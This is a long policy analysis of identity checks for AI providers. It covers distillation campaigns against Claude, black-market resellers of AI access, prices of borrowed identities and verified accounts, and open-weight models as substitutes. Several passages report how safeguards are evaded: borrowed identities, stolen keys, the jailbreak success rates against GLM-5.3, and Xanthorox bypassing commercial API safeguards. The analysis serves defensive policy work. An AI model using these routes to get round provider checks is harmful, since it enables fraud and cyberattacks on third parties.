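Developers can also use fraudulent accounts to copy a model through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids others to do it with Claude.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach through legitimate use. A news summary, *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. One network of middlemen controlled more than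 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

The accusation rests on Anthropic's own analysis of its traffic, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. None of them had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Google blocked similar attempts to copy Gemini throughout 2025, and ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that they came from private companies and researchers around the world.

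Qian argues that the proxy networks belong to a much larger public trade, which would exist without Chinese laboratories. This partly contradicts Anthropic and a White House memo of April 2026 that mentions "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Both present the networks as something the laboratories arranged to copy American models. A laboratory might not need to send its own requests, because resellers hold records of their customers' exchanges with Claude. Chinese developers claim that some resellers sell these records for training. Collections of Claude's answers circulate online, but nobody has verified where they came from.

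The campaigns don't show whether identity checks work, because Anthropic reported them in February 2026 and began asking some users for photo ID only in April. They do indicate how easily people could open accounts before then. They also show that Anthropic could monitor a campaign's traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

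### Customers who are barred and customers who mean harm

Many of the resellers' customers would be ordinary users if they lived elsewhere. Qian lists professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists in China who want better models than they can get at home. Of the 187 papers that Zhang and colleagues found, 116 had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals, and most of the authors worked at institutions in places such as China. Qian also uses Claude from mainland China and is grateful to still be able to do so without triggering an ID check.

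These people break Anthropic's rules because of where they are. Others could buy from the official provider and simply want to pay less.

Other customers mean harm. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers seeking anonymous access to the best models. The later report on LLMjacking found thieves using stolen access in their own operations, including one whose malware queried an AI model for its next steps. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, warned of "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks" if companies failed to protect their accounts.

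No study measures how many customers belong to each group. Different research methods are bound to give different answers, because searching academic papers turns up academics and investigating break-ins turns up criminals. Free or cheap access may also attract people in between, such as a student who would never steal a key but would buy a $60 subscription without asking where it came from.

Ordinary customers probably bring in most of the money that pays for bulk accounts and keeps specialists in business, and their requests hide those of the few who want malware. A regional ban can therefore weaken a rule against misuse by creating a large, harmless clientele for the people who defeat identity checks. Qian points out that a terrorist could plausibly use the same route as a developer in Beijing, but bases this on how the trade works and reports no such case.

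### Legal action against resellers

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had used customers' exposed credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI service and had sold access to others. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and sold them; and users, who made forbidden images, many of them sexual images of celebrities.

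The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. According to Microsoft, the seizure led some members to blame one another, and others posted personal details of the company's lawyers online.

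The case shows that a provider can trace some resellers without checking their identities in advance. Its effect on the trade is harder to judge. Members clearly felt exposed, and that kind of personal risk made some Silk Road 2 sellers stop. But most of the named defendants live where an American court has little power over them, and by late 2026 Google described a resale market that was still growing.

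Theft is a clear crime that prosecutors can charge. A reseller who splits up subscriptions has broken a contract, and the AI company must identify the reseller before it can sue. Zhang and colleagues found no transparent identity for the operators of 15 of the 17 resellers they studied, and only one had a valid company registration in China.

Even resellers who are easy to find may be out of reach. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describe a building in Beijing's Haidian district where about six tenants spend their days selling access to American models. They argue that the US government has the tools to pursue the resellers. Chinese law also works against the resellers, because it requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment. But Qian writes that the authorities mostly leave small transfer stations alone,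 and that the risk grows with the size of the business.

As a simpler remedy, Hou and colleagues reported all 513 projects in their study to GitHub. Before that, they had seen GitHub's warning about malicious content on only two of them.

### How resellers compare with darknet vendors

AI resellers have only weak substitutes for a darknet vendor's reviews and signing key. Chinese community lists rank the leading transfer stations by price and uptime, and a reseller can build a following under one web address. But buyers can rate only what they notice, and although they can tell if the service is slow, they struggle to tell whether an answer came from Claude Opus or a cheaper model. Zhang and colleagues compare the trade to a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't recognise quality, so honest sellers can't charge for it. In their small sample, price did not predict accuracy.

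A reseller with little reputation loses little by closing and reopening under another name. Four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified had shut by the time they published. AI customers can also switch more easily than drug buyers can, because they can point their software at another reseller and get an answer in seconds, while a drug buyer must wait days for a parcel to find out whether a new vendor is honest. A customer whose reseller disappears mainly loses any money paid in advance, and resellers seem to offer nothing like a darknet market's escrow.

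Customers must trust a reseller with their data as well as their money, because it can read every request and response that passes through its server, including a company's code. A drug buyer, by comparison, reveals a postal address. Qian reports that several Chinese developers say the real profit lies in selling these records, and that others warn of fraud and blackmail. These risks do not seem to have deterred many customers. If police secretly took over a reseller, as the Dutch police did with Hansa, they could read what each customer had asked for. Customers who had paid through WeChat or Alipay would also be easier to identify than those who had paid in cryptocurrency.

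#### Dependence on one supplier

The greatest difference between Claude resellers and drug vendors is their source of supply. Vendors still have drugs to sell after police close a drug market, but a reseller depends on Anthropic or a cloud company that runs Claude to answer every genuine request. Those companies can cut off the reseller's supply by closing the accounts it uses, and they don't need a warrant, an arrest or the reseller's name to do so.

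The provider can also compare accounts with one another, which police can't do with drug parcels. Qian gives the example of Clio, Anthropic's system for finding patterns across conversations. It identified a network of automated accounts that were using similar prompts to produce search-engine spam, and Anthropic banned them. OpenAI's new approval rule for gateways should also help, by making it clearer which middlemen aren't allowed to send it other people's requests.

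So far this power has not ended the trade. The provider sees the address of the reseller's server, not the customer's. The reseller may mix requests from dozens of people in one account and spread one person's requests over dozens of accounts, so that each account looks harmless by itself. If the provider bans an account, the merchant who supplied it can still sell another. The provider also has to be careful about disabling a stolen key, because the victim's own business may depend on it.

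Providers have a good reason to act against the resale of hoarded credits and overused subscriptions, because they lose money on both. They may be less eager to act on stolen keys, because the victim may end up paying the bill.

Prices are a rough guide to how well enforcement is working, because resellers would have to charge more if bans and identity checks were making accounts scarce. Kirk still found discounts of 70 to 90 percent in September 2026, five months after Anthropic started asking some users for ID, and Qian gives the same range for China. This is a weak test, because Anthropic checks only some users and resellers can hide rising costs by delivering a cheaper model, but it suggests that selective checks have not yet cut off the supply.

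If a provider found and shut down resellers' accounts within hours instead of weeks, resellers would have to keep buying new ones. But this would only hinder the resale of closed models. A reseller who loses access to Claude can offer open models such as Qwen or GLM instead, and some may already do so without telling their customers.

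## How much does an identity check add to the cost and risk of misuse?

An identity check probably adds tens of dollars to the cost of an AI account for someone willing to use a borrowed identity. A reseller with many customers can spread that cost over so much use that it barely affects the price. The same check can add a serious risk of arrest for someone who would otherwise sign up in their own name. Providers can make borrowed identities more expensive to use, mainly by closing bad accounts quickly and stopping one identity from opening many accounts.

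### Price, risk and gain

In a simple economic model of crime, a person goes ahead if

expected gain > price of access + (chance of identification × penalty)

The penalty is the monetary value of whatever the person would lose if investigators identified them, such as their savings, job or freedom. Suppose, for illustration, that a fraud would bring in $500, access costs $20, the chance of identification is 0.1 percent, and the fraudster would pay $50,000 to avoid the penalty. The expected cost is $20 plus $50, or $70, which is less than $500, so the fraud goes ahead.

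Now suppose the provider asks for a passport. If the fraudster shows their own, and the chance of identification rises to 2 percent, the expected cost rises to $1,020 and the fraud is no longer profitable. If they spend $30 on somebody else's identity instead, the chance of identification stays about the same and the expected cost is only $100.

The check has therefore cost this fraudster $30, not $950. In general, a check can't cost misusers more than the cheapest workaround they know about and are willing to use. It adds no cost or risk for a thief who already has a stolen API key.

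The model leaves out the difficulty of finding a seller of identities and the risk that the seller is a swindler or a police officer. People also act on the risk they perceive, which may be far from the actual risk. And we can infer little from the model about someone who wants to kill many people, because their gain isn't financial.

### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a reseller buys a borrowed identity for $30 and uses it to open one account. The account provides $200 of AI use a day, at official prices, until the provider closes it after 10 days. By then it has provided $2,000 of use, so the identity check has added 1.5 percent to the cost.

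The cost an identity check adds per dollar of use is the price of the identity divided by the total use it supports. Total use is the number of accounts the identity opens, times the days each account lasts, times its use per day. The table keeps use at $200 a day and varies the other figures.

| Life of each account | $30 identity, one account | $30 identity, ten accounts | $200 identity, one account |
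|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.5% | 0.05% | 3.3% |
| 10 days | 1.5% | 0.15% | 10% |
| 1 day | 15% | 1.5% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 360% | 36% | 2,400% |

A stricter document check might double the price of a borrowed identity from $30 to $60, which would raise the added cost from 1.5 to 3 percent. At the original $30 price, closing the account after one day instead of ten would raise the added cost to 15 percent. If one identity could previously open ten accounts, limiting each person to one account would also multiply the added cost by ten. Together, faster closure and the account limit would raise the added cost from 0.15 to 15 percent with the same document check.

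An identity that costs 15 percent of the full price of use takes a larger share of a reseller's revenue, because resellers commonly offer discounts of 70 to 90 percent. At those discounts, $200 of use a day brings in only $20 to $60. A $30 identity that lasts 10 days costs $3 a day, which the reseller can absorb. If it lasts only one day, it could take half of that day's revenue or more than all of it.

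Sharing an account mostly helps light users. Someone who wanted $10 of use a day would spend $100 over the account's life, so paying $30 for the account would add 30 percent. If twenty such people share the account, each pays $1.50 for it, and the added cost falls to 1.5 percent. A limit of one account per person does not prevent this, because the group needs only one account. The provider would have to detect the sharing or limit how much a new account can use. A limit of $20 a day would raise the group's added cost tenfold, to 15 percent.

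These measures work best against heavy users such as resellers and spammers. Someone who needs only a few dozen answers may get them before the provider notices anything, and pays $30 no matter how soon the provider closes the account.

### One identity, many accounts

The same problem arises wherever a site tries to make fake accounts expensive. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz et al., 2026) analyses defences that require a resource, such as a phone number, for each account. If a phone number costs K and can verify m accounts, and each account costs a further c, someone who buys a new number for every account pays K + c per account, while someone who verifies m accounts with each number pays K/m + c. A site that assumes the first figure overestimates the cost of an attack by a factor of up to m.

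Maleki and colleagues applied this to published prices from 2013 and 2014 for verifying Google accounts. A one-time code cost 14 cents and verified one account. A SIM card cost 14 to 42 cents, and they assumed it could verify five. Verifying sixty accounts would cost $8.74 with separate codes but only $2.02 to $5.38 with shared SIM cards, so the usual estimate would be 1.6 to 4.3 times too high. Sellers offered verified accounts for as little as 8.5 cents, less than the cheapest code, which is consistent with reusing SIM cards.

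They also compared possible remedies, using the higher SIM price. When they raised the price of a code by one cent, the honest customer paid an extra cent and the attacker, who used SIM cards, paid nothing more. A limit of three accounts per number removed the attacker's whole advantage without changing the price for a person with one account. Raising the costs that apply to every account was a poor substitute, because the honest customer's cost would have to rise by about 130 percent to bring the overestimate down to 1.2 times.

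The prices are old, and the model leaves out the burden on people with good reasons to open several accounts. But the argument applies well to AI. If resellers get their accounts some other way, requiring everyone to submit a better passport scan is like raising the price of the code.

A provider can enforce a per-person limit only if it recognises someone who returns, even with a different document. The limit also covers only that provider's own service. Someone who has paid a recruit to pass OpenAI's check could ask the same recruit to pass Anthropic's and Google's, and divide the cost among three accounts.

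### What identities and accounts cost

The best price data are for phone verification, the weakest common check. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what sellers charge to receive a sign-up code by text message, covering more than 500 platforms and nearly every country. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia.

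The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. If so, rules can make a fake account fifty times as expensive. But a buyer needs a Japanese number only if the account has to look Japanese. A Facebook account registered in one country can post about another's elections, so people can buy accounts wherever they are cheap. An AI provider that accepts phone numbers from many countries has the same weakness, because buyers can use numbers from the cheapest of those countries.

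Prices also vary by platform. Verifying an account cost an average of $0.08 worldwide for Meta, $0.12 for Amazon, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. Anton Dek, who co-led the research, says sellers recover the cost of the card from the apps in highest demand, such as Facebook and Telegram, and profit from the others.

The real price can be higher than the advertised one because some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. At the average American price, a 21 percent success rate would bring the cost to about $1.24 per verified account if failures weren't refunded. Many platforms now recognise the cheap virtual numbers that businesses rent in bulk, so a provider can raise the real price by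 rejecting those numbers.

There is much less evidence on the price of passing a check with a document and a live selfie. The $30 in the worked example comes from Qian, who writes that iris scans for Worldcoin sold for less than that. To get a verified Claude account, a recruit would also need a suitable ID and might have to repeat the check later.

More elaborate fake identities cost more. Kasada (2026), a company that sells protection against bots, describes a criminal seller who offers a made-up Canadian identity for around $200, including a social insurance number and an account with a credit-checking service. For another $200, the buyer gets a bank card and a SIM card. Paying $200 to pass the identity check in the worked example would add 10 percent to the cost of use, instead of 1.5 percent.

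Kasada argues that verification is "a price point, not a barrier". In the first quarter of 2026, it counted 13.2 million sales of accounts that sellers had labelled "verified", "KYC" or "2FA" (two-factor authentication, a second login step), for a total of $24.6 million, or under $2 each. Many of these accounts may have passed only an email or phone check, so this is not the price of passing a passport check. Criminals' advertisements also need some scepticism, since Kasada reports offers to defeat KYC checks in more than 250 countries, and fewer than 250 exist.

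### Did demand or enforcement raise the price of AI accounts?

Google found that average black-market prices for AI accounts had more than doubled in 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). The accounts included Gemini, Claude and the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin. Scarcity caused by bans and identity checks could explain the increase, but so could stronger demand.

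Sales figures help show whether prices rose because accounts became scarcer or because demand grew, since scarcity should reduce sales and stronger demand should increase them. Google reported sharply rising demand alongside the price increase. On the criminal marketplaces it follows, Kasada counted six AI account sales a day in late 2025 and 3,845 a day in the first quarter of 2026, while the number of accounts on offer barely changed.

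Kasada's *Q2 2026 Threat Report* (2026) is hard to reconcile with that jump. It gives just over 14,000 AI account sales for the whole second quarter, or about 150 a day, at $7 to $60 each. Either sales collapsed or the company counted them differently. Still, 150 a day is about twenty-five times the rate in late 2025, so both figures indicate growth since then.

Legitimate prices have also gone up. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* (2026) argues that stolen accounts become more valuable as AI companies charge more for subscriptions and usage. A surge in demand can also raise prices by itself. In the Cambridge data, the price of fake accounts rose by an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp in the month before national elections, probably because people running influence campaigns were buying them.

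Some evidence suggests that enforcement raised prices. Across the criminal market for all kinds of accounts, Kasada saw fewer sales and higher average prices in the second quarter, as scarcity would predict. But identity checks probably had little effect on the price of most AI accounts, because nearly 94 percent of the AI accounts Kasada counted that quarter were for ChatGPT products, and OpenAI asks few ChatGPT users for an ID. Demand therefore seems the likelier cause of most of the rise in AI account prices. Part of the rise may only reflect criminals selling more premium accounts and fewer basic ones, which would raise the average even if the price of each type stayed the same.

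Sellers' replacement guarantees may be a better measure of enforcement. Google's John Hultquist told the Financial Times that some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company bans the first account, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview. These sellers have to build the cost of bans into their price. If each account costs a seller $30, a month of guaranteed access costs the seller $90 when accounts last ten days and $900 when they last one day. A seller facing quicker bans would have to charge far more, shorten the guarantee or drop it. Nobody appears to publish these terms over time.

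### Do companies carry out the checks they owe?

The example assumes that the provider performs its check. Experience with shell companies, which have no real business and can hide who owns money, gives reason to doubt this. International standards require the firms that set up these companies to identify the real owner.

For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for an anonymous company. Some of the invented customers looked harmless, while others resembled corrupt officials or people who finance terrorism. Almost half the firms did not ask for proper identification, and a fifth requested no photo ID at all, according to Life & Letters (2014), a University of Texas magazine.

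Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, analysed 2,161 of these requests for confidential companies, sent to 1,639 firms. They randomly varied whether the email mentioned the international rules, possible penalties or the proper way to behave. These reminders had little effect across the whole sample, but firms in tax havens did respond to them. Those firms were also more likely to follow the rules than firms in rich countries.

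A country's laws were a poor predictor of how its firms behaved. Allred and colleagues compared firms' behaviour with each country's official grades for its rules. The grades for rules on company ownership explained less than 4 percent of the variation, and the grades for customer checks explained almost none.

The researchers repeated the test in 2020 and 2021, after many countries had tightened their rules. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports no sign of improvement and suggests that compliance may have declined. Firms also treated risky customers much like safe ones. These were early results from a conference paper, and the second round used a larger pool of firms, so the comparison is rough.

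Tax havens are the encouraging exception, having performed better in the first round. Findley and colleagues describe how large countries and international bodies had pressed them to tighten their rules, and this pressure seems to have had some effect.

The test measured only whether firms asked for a document, not whether they would have noticed a forgery. Firms that ignored the email may have been suspicious of it or just busy.

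OpenAI and Anthropic probably differ from these firms, because an automated check does not depend on a salesperson who wants the commission. Small GPU rental firms and gateways are more like them. They are more numerous than the large AI companies and compete for customers, and some may see an identity check mainly as a way to lose sales. If a KYC rule covered them, a regulator could send them test customers, as the researchers did.

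### Compulsory SIM registration

Many countries require people to show identification to use a prepaid SIM card. These rules resemble a KYC rule for AI because they cover a cheap service with millions of mostly innocent customers, and criminals can get somebody else to sign up.

GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) found no empirical evidence that registration directly reduces crime. GSMA represents the mobile operators that have to register customers, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But ENACT (2020), a project on organised crime in Africa, also found no evidence that registration reduces crime or helps the police.

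Mexico made SIM card registration compulsory in 2009 and repealed the rule three years later, after an assessment found that it had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes concerned. Statewatch, in *UK*, cites this case and notes that a criminal can ask someone else to buy the card. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* warns that the rules may also create a market in stolen or falsely registered cards.

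In the Philippines, by contrast, police reported 42.9 percent less cybercrime after full SIM registration, a figure that Manila Bulletin's *SIM card registration works* repeats. This before-and-after comparison is weak evidence, because other police work or a change in how many victims report crimes could also have caused the drop.

Few governments seem to have measured the effects of registration carefully, so the lack of evidence that it works does not prove that it fails. The Cambridge prices suggest that strict rules can make anonymous numbers more expensive. Nobody has shown that this reduces crime, perhaps because criminals can afford a few dollars or buy numbers elsewhere.

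A rule can affect local supply without closing the market. After a newer Russian law banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers stopped offering verifications with Russian numbers in September 2025. Sellers based in Russia kept offering numbers from other countries.

### What an evadable check can still do

Many misusers will not try to evade a check. Casual ones will often give up rather than spend $30 and an evening looking for an identity to borrow. Even people who know they are breaking the law can be careless. Few visitors to the websites selling denial-of-service attacks hid their network addresses, so some AI misusers would probably sign up in their own names.

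A check also makes bans last longer, because a banned user can no longer return with just a new email address. If the provider allows one verified account per person, the user needs another identity after each ban. Replacing ten banned identities would cost $300 at the price in the worked example, and the user would risk being swindled or leaving a trace with each purchase. Much of this benefit disappears without the one-account limit or a reliable way to recognise a returning face.

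Finally, the check leaves evidence. The owner of a borrowed identity may remember who recruited them and how they were paid. If fifty selfies share a background or device, investigators may be able to connect fifty accounts that otherwise looked unrelated. The threat of arrest has made some darknet sellers quit, and a check can make that threat more credible if investigators follow up on such leads.

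### When the name on file is wrong

The main objection to relying on this evidence is that the people investigators most want to find are also the most likely to have used another person's name. The record will probably be accurate for a careless teenager but may lead to a stranger if the user was a professional criminal.

When an account is opened with a borrowed identity, the person named on it may be a recruit who took a small payment and never knew what the account was for. People similarly lend their names to shell companies, and *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022) examines how this helps hide the real owners.

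When a thief uses a stolen login session, the requests appear under the name of a victim who did nothing except download a malicious file. Okta describes a partial remedy, which is to tie each session to one device so that a copy won't work elsewhere. Chrome for Windows has supported this since March 2026, but each website has to adopt it too.

A made-up identity does not lead back to a real person. According to *Inside the Account Fraud Economy* (2026), a report from the retail and hospitality security group RH-ISAC, there is no victim to notice a strange login or call the bank, so the account can build up a normal-looking history before anyone misuses it. The report cites LexisNexis's finding that fabricated identities overtook ordinary identity theft worldwide in 2025. Dead people can't report misuse of their identities either. ENACT noted that Tanzania's law did not require phone companies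 to cancel a SIM registration when its owner died, which left the details open to criminals.

A wrong name can do more harm than a missing one if the police treat it as proof. They may search an innocent person's home while the real user moves to another account. Investigators can reduce this danger by checking the name against the account's payment, device and connection locations. A stolen account will often show a sudden change in all three. An account that a reseller opened with a recruit's face may show no change, because the reseller has controlled it from the start.

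## What can a user refused by identified providers use instead?

Open-weight models are the main substitute for users whom OpenAI or Anthropic turns away. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best public closed models in general ability, and six to seven months behind in hacking. A user can run such a model at home, on rented chips, through a provider that doesn't ask for a name, or on a hacked company's servers.

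A lag this short does little to keep AI from scammers and ordinary hackers, but it matters more for tasks that only the newest closed models can do.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, identified when a public closed model first matched each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

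The lag grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla promotes open software, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

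Open models are further behind in hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as one released almost seven months earlier. Open models had been six to ten months behind on the institute's tests through most of 2025. By October 2026, the leading open model for hacking was GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured its lag with a different set of tests.

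When closed models are improving quickly, a model that is a few months behind can be much less capable. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. The leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed model completed it in six or seven.

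The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions, so someone misusing a Claude account would have had less help than these scores suggest. Kimi K3, by contrast, helped with the attacks without refusing.

A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Claude's answers. The Decoder speculates that this could explain the model's weakness, because Claude's filters block advanced hacking questions and its answers would have contained little about hacking. If this explanation is right, safeguards at closed providers can limit open models as well as individual customers.

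GLM-5.3 seems to have closed part of the gap. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system, without human help. They work at Anthropic, which had announced the same ability in its Claude Mythos Preview about five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking.

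*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

The evidence on biology is thinner. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, meaning those that could help with either medicine or weapons. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models outperformed experts with PhDs at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Open models probably have those skills by now or will soon, though this doesn't show that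 a novice could use the models to make a weapon.

### A model at home

A model's size determines who can run it. A compressed model commonly needs about half a byte of memory per parameter. One with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop has, and one with 30 billion needs about 15 gigabytes, which a good gaming graphics card has. Amazon Ergo, with about 1.1 trillion parameters, would need about 550 gigabytes. That would nearly fill the memory of a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, and such servers have typically cost more than $200,000 new.

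Most people running a model at home therefore have to use one much weaker than the models tested above. It can still write a convincing scam email, and after the download the only cost is electricity.

When a user runs a downloaded model on their own computer, nobody else can see what they ask. The site that supplied the model may have a record of the download but not of anything afterwards, so police would probably have to seize the computer to find out how the model was used. AISI points out that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can also often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

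### The same model on rented chips

Someone who can't afford to buy a large server can rent one. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, eight H100s cost $24 an hour, or $576 a day, and can run most of the leading open models.

Renting a server is poor value for light use. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's advertised prices. The same money would rent the server for less than two hours. Renting makes more sense for someone who keeps the chips busy or wants to hide their requests from an inference provider.

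The rental firm has a payment record but usually can't see the requests. A KYC rule that covered only inference providers would miss the firm's customers.

### Providers that ask for no name

Anyone with enough chips can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. This is already a large business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that one American host, Fireworks, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Some smaller hosts accept cryptocurrency and ask for at most an email address.

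The customer needs only an ordinary computer and gets a leading open model. Prices are low because many companies can host the same model. AISI put the cost of its simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, though DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far.

These hosts can read their customers' requests. Some promise not to keep them, but customers can't easily check whether they do. A host could therefore help an investigation, though it may not know the customer's name and may have little reason to look for misuse.

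A provider in a country without a KYC rule could offer the same service openly. Most countries currently have no such rule, though China does. If the United States adopted one, an American customer could pay a foreign host about the same price for the same model. The foreign host might keep good records, but American police would find them harder to get.

### Stolen computing power

Hackers can also run a model on a victim's machines. In September 2026, Google reported that it suspected UNC6508, an allegedly China-linked group, of putting open-weight models in cloud systems it had broken into. This would have kept the group's requests away from the monitoring on commercial APIs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). In April, another attacker used an exposed access token to start powerful GPUs at a victim's expense.

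The attacker pays nothing for the chips and can run any model that fits on them. The victim or the cloud company may notice the bill or the unusual load, but neither is likely to be reading the requests. Requests made with a stolen API key still go to an inference provider that can examine them.

An identity check at the cloud company would return the victim's name. This route requires the skill to break into a company, or the money to hire someone who can, so it is of little use to a casual misuser.

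| Substitute | Hardware the user needs | Cost | Capability | Who could see the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open model at home | Laptop or gaming computer; a large server for the best models | Electricity, plus the hardware | Usually well below the best open models | Nobody, unless police seize the computer |
| Open model on rented chips | Ordinary computer | About $24 an hour for eight chips at $3 each | Most leading open models | Rental firm sees payment and hours, but usually not requests |
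| Host that asks for no identity | Ordinary computer | Low, because many hosts compete | Leading open models | Host can read requests but may have no name |
| Host in a country without the rule | Ordinary computer | Much the same | Leading open models | Host, and authorities in its country |
| Stolen computing power | Ordinary computer | None for the chips | Whatever fits on the victim's machines | Victim and cloud company may notice the load or the bill |

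### What are attackers using?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026) wrote on its website that November. The attackers use programs that developers wrote to test companies' defences by directing an AI model through the steps of a break-in. They combine these programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

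This is strong evidence that attackers already use both open models and resold access. The NCSC did not publish the share of attacks that used each, so this evidence can't show which option attackers would prefer if identity checks became stricter. Resold access to closed models is also cheap.

These attacks exploited only old weaknesses, and the NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attacks were also noisy, which makes them easier to detect. Attackers who exploit old weaknesses have little need for the best closed model.

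Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike made a similar point about older open models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. In one case Loui described, an attacker gave an AI agent very basic instructions to break into a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

Many attackers still use closed models. Google Threat Intelligence Group found in February 2026 that one China-based group was using Gemini several days a week to fix its code and do research. Google reported in May that a North Korean group had sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test attacks. Google can see misuse of Gemini much better than misuse of a model on someone's own server, so its reports probably understate how much attackers use open models.

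Some customers who think they have left the big providers are still using them indirectly. A criminal service called Xanthorox advertised its own AI model, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it relied on commercial APIs whose safeguards it had bypassed. The providers of those APIs could still have seen its customers' requests.

### What happened when pornography sites had to check ages?

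There is little direct evidence on how many AI users would switch to another service to avoid an identity check. Laws that require pornography sites to verify visitors' ages provide a comparison. Louisiana's law took effect in January 2023, and many other US states later passed similar laws.

In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used Google search data to study the effects of age-verification laws. For states with a law, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of states that had no law and whose earlier searches had followed a similar pattern. They estimated the law's effect from the difference in searches between the two after it took effect. They registered their plan in advance and repeated the analysis with many different assumptions.

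Three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied, were down 51 percent, while searches for XVideos, the largest that did not, were up 48.1 percent. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a visitor appear to be in another state, were up 23.6 percent.

These figures don't show that nearly everyone who left Pornhub went to XVideos, because the percentages have different starting points. A 48 percent rise at a less popular site could offset only a small part of a 51 percent fall at a more popular one. Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits, and the data don't separate children from adults.

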